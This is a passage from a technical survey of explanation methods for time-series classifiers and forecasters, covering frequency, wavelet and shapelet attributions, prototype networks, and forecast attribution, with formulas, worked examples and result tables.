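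Single frequencies are also hard to interpret because natural rhythms seldom have one exact frequency. A voice wavers and a pulse speeds up, so each covers a band of frequencies. Even a steady wave spreads over several entries of the spectrum if its frequency falls between two of them. A steady heartbeat that repeats every 0.8 seconds has components at 1.25 hertz and its multiples, such as 2.5 hertz, but none at 2 hertz.

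FLEXtime passes the series through a bank of $L$ filters, each of which lets one band through. It then adds the filtered copies back together, with a weight $m_l$ between 0 and 1 for each band:

$$\tilde{x} = \sum_{l=1}^{L} m_l\,(h_l * x)$$

Here $h_l * x$ is the series after filter $l$. As in Dynamask, gradient descent looks for a mask that removes much of the input while preserving the prediction:

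$$\min_{m}\; D\big(f(x), f(\tilde{x})\big) + \lambda \max\Big(\frac{1}{L}\sum_{l} m_l - r,\; 0\Big)$$

$D$ measures how much the prediction worsens, and the penalty applies only when the average weight exceeds $r$. For spoken digits, Brüsch and colleagues used 128 bands and $r = 0.1$, so the mask could keep almost 13 bands at full weight without a penalty. Each band is about 31 hertz wide. The search sets 128 weights instead of 4,001, and the reader sees a few blocks instead of scattered lines. Unlike FreqRISE, the method needs the model's gradients.

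To separate the effect of the bands from that of the learned mask, Brüsch and colleagues also built FreqMask, which learns a mask over single frequencies. They kept only the top 10 percent of frequencies from each map and measured the average probability of the right class, so higher is better:

| Dataset | Random frequencies | FreqRISE | Integrated Gradients | FreqMask | FLEXtime |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
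| Spoken digits | 0.207 | 0.858 | 0.604 | 0.557 | 0.907 |
| Speaker's gender | 0.606 | 0.970 | 0.970 | 0.795 | 0.968 |
| Physical activity | 0.245 | 0.836 | 0.814 | 0.845 | 0.854 |
| Epilepsy | 0.819 | 0.933 | 0.937 | 0.861 | 0.928 |
| Heartbeats | 0.811 | 0.862 | 0.715 | 0.888 | 0.868 |
| Sleep stages | 0.289 | 0.638 | 0.714 | 0.619 | 0.746 |

FLEXtime scores best or close to best on every dataset, but the epilepsy and heartbeat results are weak evidence for it, because a random tenth of the frequencies scores nearly as well. Its lead is clearest on spoken digits and sleep stages. Brüsch and colleagues chose the number and length of FLEXtime's filters using validation data and this same measure, which gives FLEXtime an advantage over Integrated Gradients.

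FLEXtime's maps were also the smoothest on average and changed least under small noise. FreqMask's maps were usually the simplest, as measured by entropy, but they preserved the prediction much less well on digits. On synthetic series with known informative bands, FreqRISE and FLEXtime had nearly the same area under the precision-recall curve (0.94 and 0.90), while FreqMask had 0.10.

Sleep staging shows why a specialist might want explanations in frequency bands, since the stages have textbook definitions in hertz. Brüsch and colleagues averaged the maps of all correctly classified recordings in each stage. For stage N2, FLEXtime highlighted bands around 3 and 13 hertz. The 13 hertz band matches sleep spindles, bursts of 12 to 14 hertz that help define the stage. For deep sleep, FLEXtime highlighted slow waves around 2 hertz. But the map for wakefulness lacked the 8 to 13 hertz activity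 that usually marks it, perhaps because the only electrode pair was at the front of the head and these waves are strongest at the back.

A penalty on jumps between neighbouring frequency bands made the sleep maps easier to read. It cut their total variation from 16.6 to 7.0, but the probability of the right class fell from 0.746 to 0.724. FLEXtime also cannot show when a spindle occurred, because each weight applies to the whole recording.

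### Removing a frequency at one moment

The short-time Fourier transform keeps track of time by computing a separate spectrum for each of many overlapping windows. For a window of $w$ samples that moves forward $h$ samples at a time, the entry for window $m$ and frequency $k$ is

$$S_{m,k} = \sum_{j=0}^{w-1} x_{mh+j}\; g_j\; e^{-2\pi i jk/w}$$

where the weights $g_j$ fade out towards the window's edges. The window length sets a trade-off. In an ECG with 500 samples per second, a 16-sample window lasts 32 milliseconds and its frequencies are 31 hertz apart, too coarse to tell a P wave from a T wave by frequency. A 128-sample window separates frequencies 4 hertz apart but lasts 256 milliseconds, so it blurs the QRS complex with its neighbours.

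Chung, Jo and colleagues (2024), in *Time is Not Enough*, use this transform in SpectralX. It removes cells of the table of windows and frequencies, inverts the transform and queries the classifier. LIME, KernelSHAP and RISE all work inside it, and Chung and colleagues add a scheme of their own with two parts:

- Insertion starts from a background signal, made from the frequency band that is strong and steady throughout the series. It reveals random sets of ten cells of the real signal, 2,000 sets per round, and averages the class probability over the sets that contain each cell. The best cell joins the ranking, and the next round ranks the rest.
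- Deletion starts from the real signal, replaces random sets of cells with the background, and picks the cell whose loss lowers the probability most.

The combined version weights deletion at 0.8 and insertion at 0.2. All series in a class share the same random sets, which saves computation but produces an explanation for the class rather than for an individual patient.

The combined scheme located the informative cells with a precision of 0.55 on synthetic series whose classes differed in which frequency occurred at which time. LIME reached 0.49, KernelSHAP 0.44 and insertion alone 0.29.

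Chung and colleagues then compared time with time-frequency on nine public datasets and three classifiers. They removed the top segment or top cell and measured the drop in class probability. Time-frequency did better for every explainer except KernelSHAP, but never by more than 0.008. Results for the same explainer usually varied by 0.04 to 0.08 between classifiers. They point out that removing a cell takes away one band for 16 steps, while removing a segment takes away every band, so an equal drop already favours time-frequency. On outlines of arrowheads, whose frequencies stay constant along the series, several explainers did better in time.

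They also report that time-frequency explanations were more stable under noise, with 68 to 72 percent of the top eight parts staying the same, compared with 56 to 60 percent for explanations in time. However, they added noise to the raw series in one case and to the strengths of the frequencies in the other, so part of the gap may come from this difference.

Frequencies can also help produce a better attribution map in time. *FREQuency ATTribution* (Mercier, Dengel and Ahmed, 2026) presents FreqAtt, which finds the frequencies that matter to the model, then uses them either to filter the signal or to mark the relevant stretches of the input. In a benchmark with a wide range of metrics, Mercier and colleagues found that FreqAtt highlighted relevant areas better than existing methods and was more robust to fluctuations in the signal. It did especially well when they filtered the signal first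 and then ran an ordinary attribution method. A map made this way explains the model's output for the filtered signal, so a user should first check that filtering left the prediction unchanged.

### Wavelets and several resolutions

A wavelet transform avoids having to choose one window length. Its simplest version, the Haar transform, replaces each pair of neighbouring samples with their average and half their difference. (Software usually scales both by a constant.) This is what it does to a flat series of eight samples with one spike:

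| Samples | 1 and 2 | 3 and 4 | 5 and 6 | 7 and 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Values | 4, 4 | 4, 4 | 4, 12 | 4, 4 |
| Average | 4 | 4 | 8 | 4 |
| Half difference | 0 | 0 | −4 | 0 |

The differences capture fast changes and show where they happen, which here is only in the third pair. Repeating the procedure on the four averages captures changes half as fast, and so on. In the 500-sample ECG, the first set of differences covers roughly 125 to 250 hertz. The fifth covers 8 to 16 hertz, and each of its values spans 32 samples, or 64 milliseconds. Slower changes therefore get a narrower frequency band but a less precise position in time.

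Tran, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *MIX*, treat the raw series and each level of averages and differences as separate views of the same recording. Their method has three phases:

1. Explain every view separately with a version of Integrated Gradients, and add up the scores over overlapping segments.
2. Select the best-scoring view, take its top segments, and recompute the scores in the other views with priority for these "keystone" features.
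3. Go through all the views, pick the most informative segments one after another, and map them back to the view that the user prefers, usually time.

The second phase changes the path of Integrated Gradients, and the order in which inputs move along a path affects the credit each receives, as in the two-input product. The new scores in one view therefore depend on whether the best view was identified correctly.

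Tran and colleagues compared MIX with LIMESegment, SpectralX and one other method on 11 datasets, with three networks for each. MIX was the most faithful method in 24 of the 33 combinations and the most robust in 27. In synthetic series with a known answer, noise hid the evidence in the raw view, but MIX found it in the finest differences. In some real series a coarser view was cleaner, and they conclude that no single view is always best. So far, MIX handles only series with one channel.

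### When two maps cannot show the same feature

A short window gives poor frequencies because of a general limit. Let $N_t$ be the number of nonzero samples in a series of length $n$, and $N_f$ the number of nonzero entries in its spectrum. The uncertainty principle for finite series states that

$$N_t\,N_f \ge n$$

In a series of eight samples, a single spike occupies one time point and all eight frequencies, so the product of the two counts is 8. A one-cycle cosine occupies two frequencies and six time points, since it is zero at the other two, so the product is 12. No series of this length can occupy just one time point and two frequencies.

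Rezaei, Halev and Liu (2025), in *On the Necessity of Multi-Domain Explanation*, apply this limit to explanations. They compute one map over time and another over frequency, then check whether the two maps could be a series and its spectrum. If the time map marks one point and the frequency map marks one frequency and its mirror entry, the product of the two counts is 2, which is below the limit. The maps therefore highlight different things, and the user should see both.

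Real maps have few exact zeros, so they use a version with tolerances. After scaling each map to length 1, let $\epsilon_t$ and $\epsilon_f$ be the lengths of what remains outside the selected cells. Then

$$N_t\,N_f \ge n\,\big(1 - (\epsilon_t + \epsilon_f)\big)^2$$

With one time point, two frequencies and both remainders at 0.2, the right side is $8 \times 0.36 = 2.9$, so the maps conflict. With both remainders at 0.3, it falls to 1.3 and the test detects no conflict. The algorithm tries every pair of selection sizes and reports a conflict if any pair violates the limit. If none does, the test is inconclusive, because the maps may still show different features.

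A conflict shows that the two maps differ, but it does not show that the model uses both a shape and a rhythm. For the raised cosine and the network that returns its first sample, the time map marks one sample and the frequency map marks three entries. The product of these counts is 3, below the minimum of 8, yet the network uses only one feature. The conflict arises because Integrated Gradients and relevance propagation multiply each wave's gradient by its strength, and only three entries of this spectrum are nonzero.

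Plain gradients cannot conflict in this way. By the chain rule, the gradient over the spectrum is, up to scaling, the Fourier transform of the gradient over time, so the limit always holds. Rezaei and colleagues found no conflicts for plain gradients in any test, which they attribute to the lack of a baseline. LIME's maps conflicted in 64 to 100 percent of the real samples because its default settings force every map to be sparse. In one example, averaging 100 runs of LIME removed the conflict.

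Other explainers fell in between. For Integrated Gradients, the maps conflicted in these percentages of samples:

| Dataset and task | Fully connected | ResNet | InceptionTime | Temporal convolutional | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECG, adult or newborn | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Star brightness, type of star | 10 | 7 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Los Angeles temperature, forecast | 1 | 45 | 21 | 32 | 0 |
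| Stock price, forecast | 0 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| San Francisco traffic, forecast | 79 | 58 | 55 | 0 | 1 |
| Australian electricity demand, forecast | 58 | 95 | 84 | 39 | 48 |

Conflicts were much more common in forecasting than in classification. In the forecasts that Rezaei and colleagues show, the time map highlights the latest value and the frequency map highlights a season, and a good forecaster plausibly uses both. But the same stock prices gave no conflicts with three networks and only conflicts with the other two, so the data alone do not determine whether one map is enough.

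Tests on synthetic data with known features show that conflict is an unreliable signal. When series contained both a short shape and a rhythm, Integrated Gradients explanations conflicted on 40 percent of one class and 4 percent of the other with ResNet, and never with the fully connected network. With InceptionTime, DeepLift explanations conflicted on more than 40 percent of series that contained only the shape.

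### Choosing a domain

A frequency map suits a steady rhythm, while a time map suits a brief event. If a rhythm starts and stops, time-frequency or wavelet maps can show both its frequency and when it occurred.

The best domain also depends on the task. FreqRISE explained gender classification best in frequency and digit classification best in time-frequency, although both networks classified the same recordings. The choice also depends on the reader. Sleep specialists define stages in hertz and cardiologists name waves by their place in the heartbeat, so each can check a map only in a domain that uses those terms. Forecasts often combine the latest value with a seasonal pattern, so it is sensible to show time and frequency side by side from the start.

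The network may still have learned something that neither the signal nor the task suggests, like the network that recognised the digit zero by its planted low-frequency noise. A quick probe is to feed it pure sine waves of many frequencies and strengths and record the output. Rezaei and colleagues found this way that convolutional networks can respond similarly to a weak high-frequency wave and a strong low-frequency one. A high score for a frequency in such a network may therefore reflect how steeply the signal rises rather than how often it repeats. If the probe or a conflict between maps reveals something that the chosen domain hides, the user should add a map in the other domain.

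No experiment yet shows which domain to choose when several are plausible. *One Wave To Explain Them All*, which argues for wavelets, notes that researchers have often overlooked the question. Brüsch and colleagues leave the choice to subject-matter experts because no method can identify the correct domain. Deletion scores cannot decide it because they are not comparable between domains. Rezaei and Liu's earlier work on explanation spaces proposed picking the domain with the sparsest map, but this is also risky. FreqMask's maps for spoken digits were simpler than FLEXtime's but much less faithful.

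Automatic selection has the same problems. *Unified Time Series Explanations via Amortized Optimization and Instance-level Multi-Expert Knowledge Distillation* describes a system that picks, for each input, the map with the best combined faithfulness and robustness from a pool of explainers. If the pool contained maps from several domains, the choice would depend on how the faithfulness test removes evidence in each domain. Readers' preferences don't yet settle which domain to use either, because the students in Chung and colleagues' user study ranked four explainers that all worked in time-frequency.

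## Shapelets and prototypes

Shapelets and prototypes explain a prediction by comparing the input with a typical pattern. The maps described so far mark parts of the input, and the reader has to work out what a marked part means. Most models that use shapelets or prototypes are interpretable by design, because they classify by making the same comparison.

A shapelet is a short pattern whose presence in a series helps to tell classes apart. To measure presence, we slide the pattern $s$, of length $\ell$, along the series $x$, compute the distance at each position $i$, and keep the smallest:

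$$d(x, s) = \min_i \sqrt{\sum_{j=1}^{\ell} (x_{i+j-1} - s_j)^2}$$

The pattern (1, 3, 1) has distance 0 to the series (0, 1, 3, 1, 0, 0), which contains it. In (0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0), the closest stretch is (1, 1, 1), which is 2 too low in the middle, so the distance is 2. A threshold of 1 separates the two series, and a reader can check the rule by hand. The distance is the minimum over all positions, so the spike can come early or late.

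### Searching for the best pattern

Ye and Keogh introduced shapelets in *Time Series Shapelets* (2009). The leading classifier at the time was the nearest neighbour method, which gives a series the label of the most similar training series. It has to store and search the whole training set, and its only explanation for a label is another complete series.

The original search treats every subsequence of every training series as a candidate. It computes each candidate's distance to all training series and finds the distance threshold with the highest information gain. Information gain is the reduction in uncertainty about the class, measured by entropy, $-\sum p \log_2 p$ over the classes. For example, five heartbeats with hypertrophy and five normal ones have an entropy of 1 bit. Suppose a threshold puts four hypertrophy beats on the near side, and the fifth with all the normal beats on the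 far side. The near side has entropy 0 and the far side 0.65 bits. The average weighted by size is 0.39 bits, so the gain is 0.61 bits.

Testing every subsequence as a candidate shapelet is slow. A hundred series of 400 samples each contain about 7.9 million subsequences of three or more samples, and the search has to slide each subsequence along all hundred series. Later methods discard most candidates early or search only among clusters of similar ones.

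The first shapelet classifiers were decision trees in which each branch tested for one pattern. Mueen, Keogh and Young objected in *Logical-Shapelets* that this limits a shapelet to testing whether a pattern is present. The shapelet transform, introduced in 2012, separates the search for shapelets from the classifier. It finds the $k$ best shapelets in one pass and describes each series by its distances to them, and any standard classifier can learn from these distances. A linear classifier, for example, gives each shapelet a weight.

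The transform discards the positions of the matches, however. The series (1, 3, 1, 0, 0, −1, −3, −1) and (−1, −3, −1, 0, 0, 1, 3, 1) both have distance 0 to the upward spike and distance 0 to the downward one, so a classifier that uses only these distances can't tell them apart. *INSHAPE* (Lee, Lee and Lee, 2026) tested four shapelet models on this kind of problem. In one dataset the class depended on the order of two peaks, and in the other on whether the peaks were 20 or 50 steps apart. With shapelets as long as one peak, all four models scored between 0.50 and 0.55, which is close to guessing. Shapelets long enough to span both peaks solve the problem, but they also include the background between the peaks, so the reader can't see which part matters. The same trade-off would apply to an ECG classifier that relies on the interval between two waves.

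### Learning shapelets, and whether they look like anything

LTS, a method from 2014, learns the values of a shapelet by gradient descent, together with a linear classifier. Gradient descent needs a smooth function, so LTS replaces the minimum over positions with a soft minimum, an average in which the smallest distances have nearly all the weight. In the example above, the distances from (1, 3, 1) to the four positions in the flat series are 2.24, 2, 2.24 and 3.16. Weighting each distance $d$ by $e^{-10d}$ gives an average of 2.04, close to the true minimum of 2.

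This procedure can learn a pattern that does not resemble real data. Suppose training turns (1, 3, 1) into (1, 30, 1). The distance to the series with the spike is now 27 and the distance to the flat one is 29. The gap is still 2, so a threshold of 28 separates the two series as well as before, even though neither contains a value near 30. In *SHAPEX*, Huang, Jin and colleagues (2025) note that modern shapelets no longer have to be literal subsequences, and describe them as prototypical patterns that a model learns.

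One reply is to penalise the drift. ShapeConv, from 2024, uses the filters of a convolutional network as shapelets, which works because of the identity

$$\lVert x - s \rVert^2 = \lVert x \rVert^2 + \lVert s \rVert^2 - 2\, x \cdot s$$

A filter computes the product $x \cdot s$, so for given norms of $x$ and $s$, a larger response means a smaller distance. ShapeConv adds a penalty that keeps the filters interpretable as real patterns. Huang and colleagues use a similar penalty, a matching loss equal to the distance between each shapelet and the stretch it matches best. Removing it lowered their method's area under the precision-recall curve for locating the QRS complex in ECGs from 0.72 to 0.24, so keeping the shapelets close to real data made the explanations more accurate.

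A pattern that occurs nowhere in the data can also be justified. For example, the average of a hundred normal heartbeats may be more typical than any one of them. But Lee and colleagues point out that patterns fitted to a whole dataset are often too smooth or fit individual series badly, which makes them poor explanations of a single case.

### How a prototype network classifies

A prototype is a typical example, or part of one, with which a model compares its input. Małkus, Bobek and Nalepa (2025), in *ProtoTSNet*, adapted a 2019 image classifier that justifies its labels in the form "this looks like that". Their network for multivariate series does the following:

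1. Make 32 copies of the series and blank out a random set of channels in each. If the copies keep half the channels, each copy of a twelve-lead ECG has six leads.
2. Pass each copy through its own small convolutional encoder, which returns one hidden value per time step.
3. Mix the 32 hidden values at each time step, using the same table of weights throughout.
4. Slide each prototype, a stored piece of hidden series, along the result. At each position, turn the squared distance $D$ into a similarity, $\log\frac{D+1}{D+\epsilon}$, and keep the largest.
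5. For each class, multiply the similarities by that class's weights and add them up. The class with the highest total wins.

The constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. If it is 0.0001, a perfect match has a similarity of 9.2, a squared distance of 1 gives 0.69, and a squared distance of 9 gives 0.11, so only close matches contribute much. The network computes its answer from a weighted sum of similarities for each class, with weights that start at 1 for a prototype's own class and −0.5 for the others. Suppose a heartbeat has a similarity of 2.0 to a hypertrophy prototype and 0.7 to a normal one. With the starting weights, hypertrophy scores 2.0 − 0.35 = 1.65 and normal scores 0.7 − 1.0 = −0.3.

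During training, one penalty pulls each series towards a prototype of its own class, and another pushes it away from the prototypes of other classes. Training also periodically replaces each prototype with the hidden representation of the closest training segment. This projection is the strictest answer to the objection that learned shapelets need not match any real data, because each prototype then corresponds to a segment of a real recording that the program can display.

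Małkus and colleagues split the channels among separate encoders because some channels may be noise, and a single encoder would mix them with the informative ones. The split also provides a score for each channel:

$$I_m = \sum_j \Big|\sum_i \delta_{im}\, w_{ij}\Big|$$

Here $\delta_{im}$ is 1 if encoder $i$ receives channel $m$ and 0 otherwise, and $w_{ij}$ is the weight from encoder $i$ to mixed value $j$. Suppose there are two encoders, with weights (0.5, −0.2) and (0.1, 0.8). V1 feeds both, so it scores |0.5 + 0.1| + |−0.2 + 0.8| = 1.2. Lead I feeds only the first, so it scores |0.5| + |−0.2| = 0.7.

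These scores are cruder than the rest of the explanation. They leave out what each encoder does with its channels, and weights of opposite sign can cancel even though the network uses both encoders. Małkus and colleagues add that giving each encoder more channels can inflate the scores. The scores are also the same for every prototype. Even if a prototype matches only because of V1, the explanation highlights the stretch in all twelve leads.

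In a test on a synthetic dataset with two informative channels and one useless one, the scores correctly identified the useless channel. The results were less reassuring on recordings of sign-language hand movements, where Małkus and colleagues counted how often the prototype most similar to an input belonged to the input's true class. The median over 15 classes was about 90 percent, but one class had 40 percent and another only 8 percent.

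### INSHAPE: patterns for each series

INSHAPE, from Lee and colleagues, selects stretches of the input itself, so its patterns fit each series by construction. A standard change-point algorithm first cuts the series into segments. A selector network then gives each segment a probability of being kept, and a random draw turns the probabilities into a mask $g$ of ones and zeros. A second network, the predictor, classifies the series with the unselected segments set to zero. The two networks train together to minimise

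$$\mathbb{E}\big[L\big(y,\, h(x \odot g)\big) + \lambda \lVert g \rVert_0\big]$$

where $h$ is the predictor, $L$ is its classification error, and $\lVert g \rVert_0$ counts the ones in the mask. Because the kept segments stay in their original places, the predictor can use their order and spacing, which the shapelet transform discards.

Lee and colleagues evaluated INSHAPE on two standard archives, the 128 single-channel datasets of UCR and the 30 multivariate datasets of UEA. On UCR, its mean accuracy was 0.841, higher than that of five older shapelet models and of SoftShape restricted to its selected segments (0.782). The full version of SoftShape, which processes the whole series, reached 0.840. On UEA, INSHAPE's mean accuracy was 0.743, followed by 0.728 for the Shapelet Bottleneck Model (SBM), which classifies from shapelet distances. Their average ranks were almost equal, at 2.55 and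 2.57.

INSHAPE kept 2.4 segments per series on UCR, and they covered 49 percent of the time steps, which makes for a coarse explanation. The older models LTS and SBM are harder to interpret than they look, because all their shapelets overlaid on a series covered 98 percent of it. When Lee and colleagues let SBM use only its three most heavily weighted shapelets, its accuracy fell from 0.738 to 0.422. Some loss was inevitable because they had not retrained it for three shapelets, but the drop shows that a figure of a model's top three shapelets can leave out most of what the model uses.

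INSHAPE describes a whole class by clustering the selected segments from all training series and taking the cluster centres as general patterns. On a heartbeat dataset, two classes shared the same early pattern and differed in which later pattern was more common. When Lee and colleagues replaced each selected segment with its nearest general pattern, mean accuracy on 18 UCR datasets was 0.815, compared with 0.868 for the real segments, so the general patterns preserve most but not all of the evidence.

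INSHAPE is also vulnerable to signaling, a failure of learned masks in which the position of the gaps reveals the class. Its selector judges each segment separately, which makes it harder to encode the class in a complex pattern of gaps but does not rule out a simple pattern.

### ShapeX: shapelets for a model that already exists

A hospital that wants to explain its present classifier can't replace it with a prototype network. For this case, Huang and colleagues' method, ShapeX, learns shapelets separately and uses them to decide where to cut the series:

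1. Train a small set of shapelets on labelled data. Besides the matching loss, one term rewards shapelets that predict the class, and another discourages duplicates.
2. Slide the shapelets along the new series and compute how strongly each one matches at every time step, relative to the others.
3. Take the time steps where a shapelet's match exceeds a threshold as one segment.
4. Compute Shapley values for the segments by querying the classifier, with a straight line between a segment's two edges as the filler.

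To save time, ShapeX only considers coalitions of segments connected to the one it is scoring. The amount of computation for each score is then proportional to the number of segments.

ShapeX located the marked QRS complexes in ECGs with an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.72, compared with 0.66 for TimeX++, the next best method. Filling with zeros instead of straight lines lowered ShapeX's score only to 0.71, but using shapelets from ShapeFormer, a model that learns them for classification, lowered it to 0.47. On synthetic series, ShapeX scored 0.64 and TimeX++ 0.37 when the informative pattern was no taller than the background, and 0.81 and 0.64 when it was taller. Huang and colleagues conclude that methods like TimeX++ tend to mark outliers. When they removed the lowest-scored time steps on 112 UCR datasets, the classifier's performance held up best on average with ShapeX's scores.

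The shapelets come from the labels in the data, not from the classifier's outputs, so they show what distinguishes the classes, while the classifier may rely on something else, such as electrical noise at one hospital. The Shapley step would give the QRS complex a low score if the classifier ignored it, but noise that matches no shapelet never becomes a segment and so cannot receive a score. Huang and colleagues describe the scores as causal, but they define the effect as the change in the model's output when a segment is masked, so the claim is about the model's behaviour, not the heart's. ShapeX works only on single-channel series, and the user has to choose the number and length of the shapelets and the threshold.

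### Predictions that add up over segments

Another way to build a readable model is to make its output a sum with one term per segment. The classifier in *TimeSliver* describes each short segment $k$ in two ways. $Z_{ki}$ is the share of its samples that fall into value range $i$, and $Q_{kj}$ is a learned feature. The score of a class is linear in their products:

$$\hat{y} = \sum_{i,j} w_{ij} \sum_k Z_{ki}\, Q_{kj} = \sum_k \Big(\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\, Z_{ki}\, Q_{kj}\Big)$$

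Swapping the order of the sums gives each segment its own contribution, which can be positive or negative. The raw contributions add up to the output, but the published scores do not, because each product is divided by the largest product for the same pair of features.

On four synthetic datasets, these scores located the informative time steps with areas under the precision-recall curve of 0.94 to 0.99, compared with 0.59 to 0.95 for TimeX++. In an ablation, the researchers replaced $Z$ with a projection of the raw values. The model was still a sum over segments and equally accurate, but its localization score fell by 17 percent on average, so the sum alone does not guarantee good localization.

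Xie, Tan and colleagues (2026) note in *AnchorMoE* that a model whose output is an exact sum can rely on background noise, and its explanation will then accurately show that reliance. To keep noise out of the sum, their classifier weights each segment's term by an estimate of its reliability. Those weights and part of each segment's encoding depend on all the other segments, so changing one second of a recording can change the credit for another.

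Like a saliency map, TimeSliver and AnchorMoE show which parts of the input contributed to a prediction and how much. They don't show a typical pattern, so a cardiologist learns that the QRS complex raised the hypertrophy score but not what kind of QRS complex the model would classify as normal.

### What readable models cost in accuracy

Prototype networks can be much less accurate than other classifiers. Małkus and colleagues compared eight classifiers on the 30 UEA datasets. ProtoTSNet had the best average rank of the models that are interpretable by design, at 3.90. ROCKET, which feeds the outputs of thousands of random filters to a linear classifier, had a better average rank of 2.73. On recordings of worm movements, ROCKET was right 91 percent of the time and ProtoTSNet 39 percent. On handwriting, ROCKET scored 60 percent and ProtoTSNet 20 percent. ProtoTSNet was more accurate on a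 few other datasets, such as bird calls, where it scored 69 percent and ROCKET 52 percent.

Other comparisons show a smaller cost, or none:

| Interpretable model | Datasets | Mean accuracy | Compared with | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SBM, shapelet distances only | 128 UCR | 0.738 | InterpGN, which adds a deep network to SBM | 0.799 |
| INSHAPE | 128 UCR | 0.841 | Full SoftShape | 0.840 |
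| TimeSliver | 26 UEA | 0.756 | InceptionTime | 0.743 |
| PDFTime | 10 UEA | 0.783 | The same design with a linear output layer | 0.754 |

*Prototype-Guided Classification Sub-Task Decoupling Framework* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces PDFTime, whose prototypes are running averages of hidden values and are not projected onto real data. The prototypes improve accuracy, but they can only be illustrated with series that lie near them. AnchorMoE also did well, with an average rank of 1.42 among ten classifiers on 18 UEA datasets. Those datasets exclude the worm and handwriting data on which ProtoTSNet did worst, so the result doesn't show that the hard cases are solved.

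The loss in accuracy seems to depend on the constraint placed on the model. Requiring the output to be a sum over segments lowers accuracy only a little. Requiring it to depend on a few recognisable patterns lowers accuracy more, as the first row of the table and INSHAPE's general patterns suggest. Restricting the form of the argument can also reduce accuracy. When Małkus and colleagues increased a penalty on negative weights until the network hardly ever used arguments of the form "this is not class 1 because it looks like class 2", accuracy on the hand movements fell from 88.3 to 85.2 percent.

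### What "this looks like that" proves

When a prototype network shows a matching pair, their similarity did enter the sum with the weight shown, but the two stretches may not look alike because the network compares hidden values. For example, if an encoder returns the largest value in each window of three samples, the stretches (1, 3, 1) and (3, 0, 0) both become 3. Their hidden distance is 0 and their similarity is the highest possible, so the network would show a spike and a falling edge as a perfect match. Two beats that look identical can also be far apart in hidden space, just as a ripple of 0.02 millivolts could flip a classifier's label. Projecting prototypes onto real stretches doesn't fix this, since it guarantees only that each prototype is real.

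A network can avoid the problem by comparing series in a form that people can see. *Bridging Neural Networks and Dynamic Time Warping for Adaptive Time Series Classification* (Qu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) builds prototypes by merging similar neighbouring samples of real series until only a short sequence is left. After a linear rescaling, the model compares this sequence with the input using dynamic time warping, which matches the samples of two series in order and lets one sample match several. A reader can draw the matches as lines between the two curves. Training adjusts the prototypes, so they can drift away from real data as learned shapelets do. The model did significantly better than earlier approaches when labelled data was scarce and stayed competitive when it was plentiful.

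A reader can see that an input matches a prototype without knowing which properties mattered. Dynamic time warping gives a distance of zero between (1, 3, 3, 1) and the prototype (1, 3, 1), because both middle samples pair with the 3. The width of the spike therefore hardly affects the match, which is a serious problem if the diagnosis depends on a wide QRS complex. Many shapelet programs instead remove differences in height by rescaling every window to mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so the tiny bump (0, 0.1, 0) matches (1, 3, 1) exactly. In both cases the reader sees a tall, narrow spike next to the input and may assume that both its height and its width matter.

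The formulas for these simple distances show what the comparison ignores, but with a deep encoder we have to experiment to find out. An engineer can make the patient's QRS complex 20 percent wider, or make the original 20 percent taller, and measure how far each change lowers its similarity to the prototype. If only the widening lowers it, the caption under the matching pair should mention width.

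## Explaining forecasts and the features inside pretrained models

Explaining a classifier's output takes one score per input cell, because the output is a single number. A forecaster outputs a table, and each cell of that table needs its own set of scores. Suppose a network reads the last 96 hours of four hourly measurements from an electricity transformer and forecasts all four for the next 24 hours. The input has 96 × 4 = 384 cells and the output has 24 × 4 = 96, so a full attribution has 384 × 96 = 36,864 scores.

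Nobody can read that many numbers, so most methods average them. Here are the scores that two forecasters might give to two past readings of one channel:

| Past reading | Forecaster A, 1 hour ahead | Forecaster A, 12 hours ahead | Forecaster B, 1 hour ahead | Forecaster B, 12 hours ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latest | 4 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 12 hours ago | 0 | 4 | 2 | 2 |

Forecaster A predicts the next hour from the latest reading, and the value 12 hours ahead from the reading at the same clock time a day earlier. Forecaster B always blends the two readings. In both forecasters, each reading's score averaged over the forecast steps is 2, and each forecast step's score averaged over the past readings is also 2, so neither average distinguishes the forecasters. Averaging over output channels can lose more information, because a reading's effects on the oil temperature and load forecasts may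 cancel.

Explaining only one property of the forecast also shrinks the table. *PAX-TS* (2025) perturbs the input steps and measures how a chosen property, such as the forecast's maximum, changes. In one example, the first 19 input steps raised the predicted maximum and the last one lowered it. This suits a grid operator who only needs to know about the peak.

### Scores for each past step and each future step

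*TempShap* (Zhao, Chelnokova and colleagues, 2026) estimates Shapley values for the effect of every input cell on every forecast value. It uses permutation sampling, which replaces the input cells with training averages, then restores them one at a time in a random order and records how each restored cell changes the forecast. Each model run returns the entire forecast, so in the transformer example a single order takes 385 runs and gives a rough estimate of all 36,864 scores. The method also goes through each order in reverse. For a linear forecaster, one order and its reverse give the exact values.

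By default, the scores divide up the squared error rather than the forecast, so they can be computed only once the true values are known. Suppose the true value is 12, the forecast with everything masked is 10, and restoring one cell moves it to 14. The squared error is 4 both times, so the cell scores zero even though it moved the forecast by 4 units. The default scores are useful for finding which inputs made a forecaster more accurate. A planner who wants to know why tomorrow's forecast is high needs the variant that scores the forecast itself.

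In a test with 24 input steps and 8 channels, one channel mattered only around step 9 and another only around step 17. TempShap placed the centres of these two periods at steps 9.4 and 16.4. GroupSegment-SHAP, which assigns importance to groups of channels over a stretch of time, placed them at 13.0 and 11.5.

Zhao and colleagues used the table to rank the channels in real weather data by their total importance up to each forecast step, then checked when the ranking stopped changing. It settled by the second of 24 steps for a linear forecaster, but only by the sixteenth for an LSTM. A single channel ranking would not show this. The profiles over past steps were less informative, since most were nearly flat.

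TempShap's rankings also beat those of PAX-TS in 24 of 27 deletion runs when the rankings kept the sign of the scores, but in only 14 of 27 when they dropped it. The advantage also disappeared when the test filled the deleted cells with values predicted from the remaining ones instead of averages, so it depends partly on how the test fills those cells.

Li, Ravikiran and Gautam (2026), in *NVExplain*, present a cheaper method that scores past steps against forecast steps and leaves out channels. It slides a window along the series, takes the network's hidden state for each position, and measures the distance $m$ between successive hidden states. The score of past step $j$ for forecast step $h$ is

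$$S(j,h) = \sum_{a=0}^{j-1} m_{t-1-a}\, e^{-a/s_h}$$

where $t$ is the present and $s_h$ grows with $h$. A softmax then turns the scores for each forecast step into shares.

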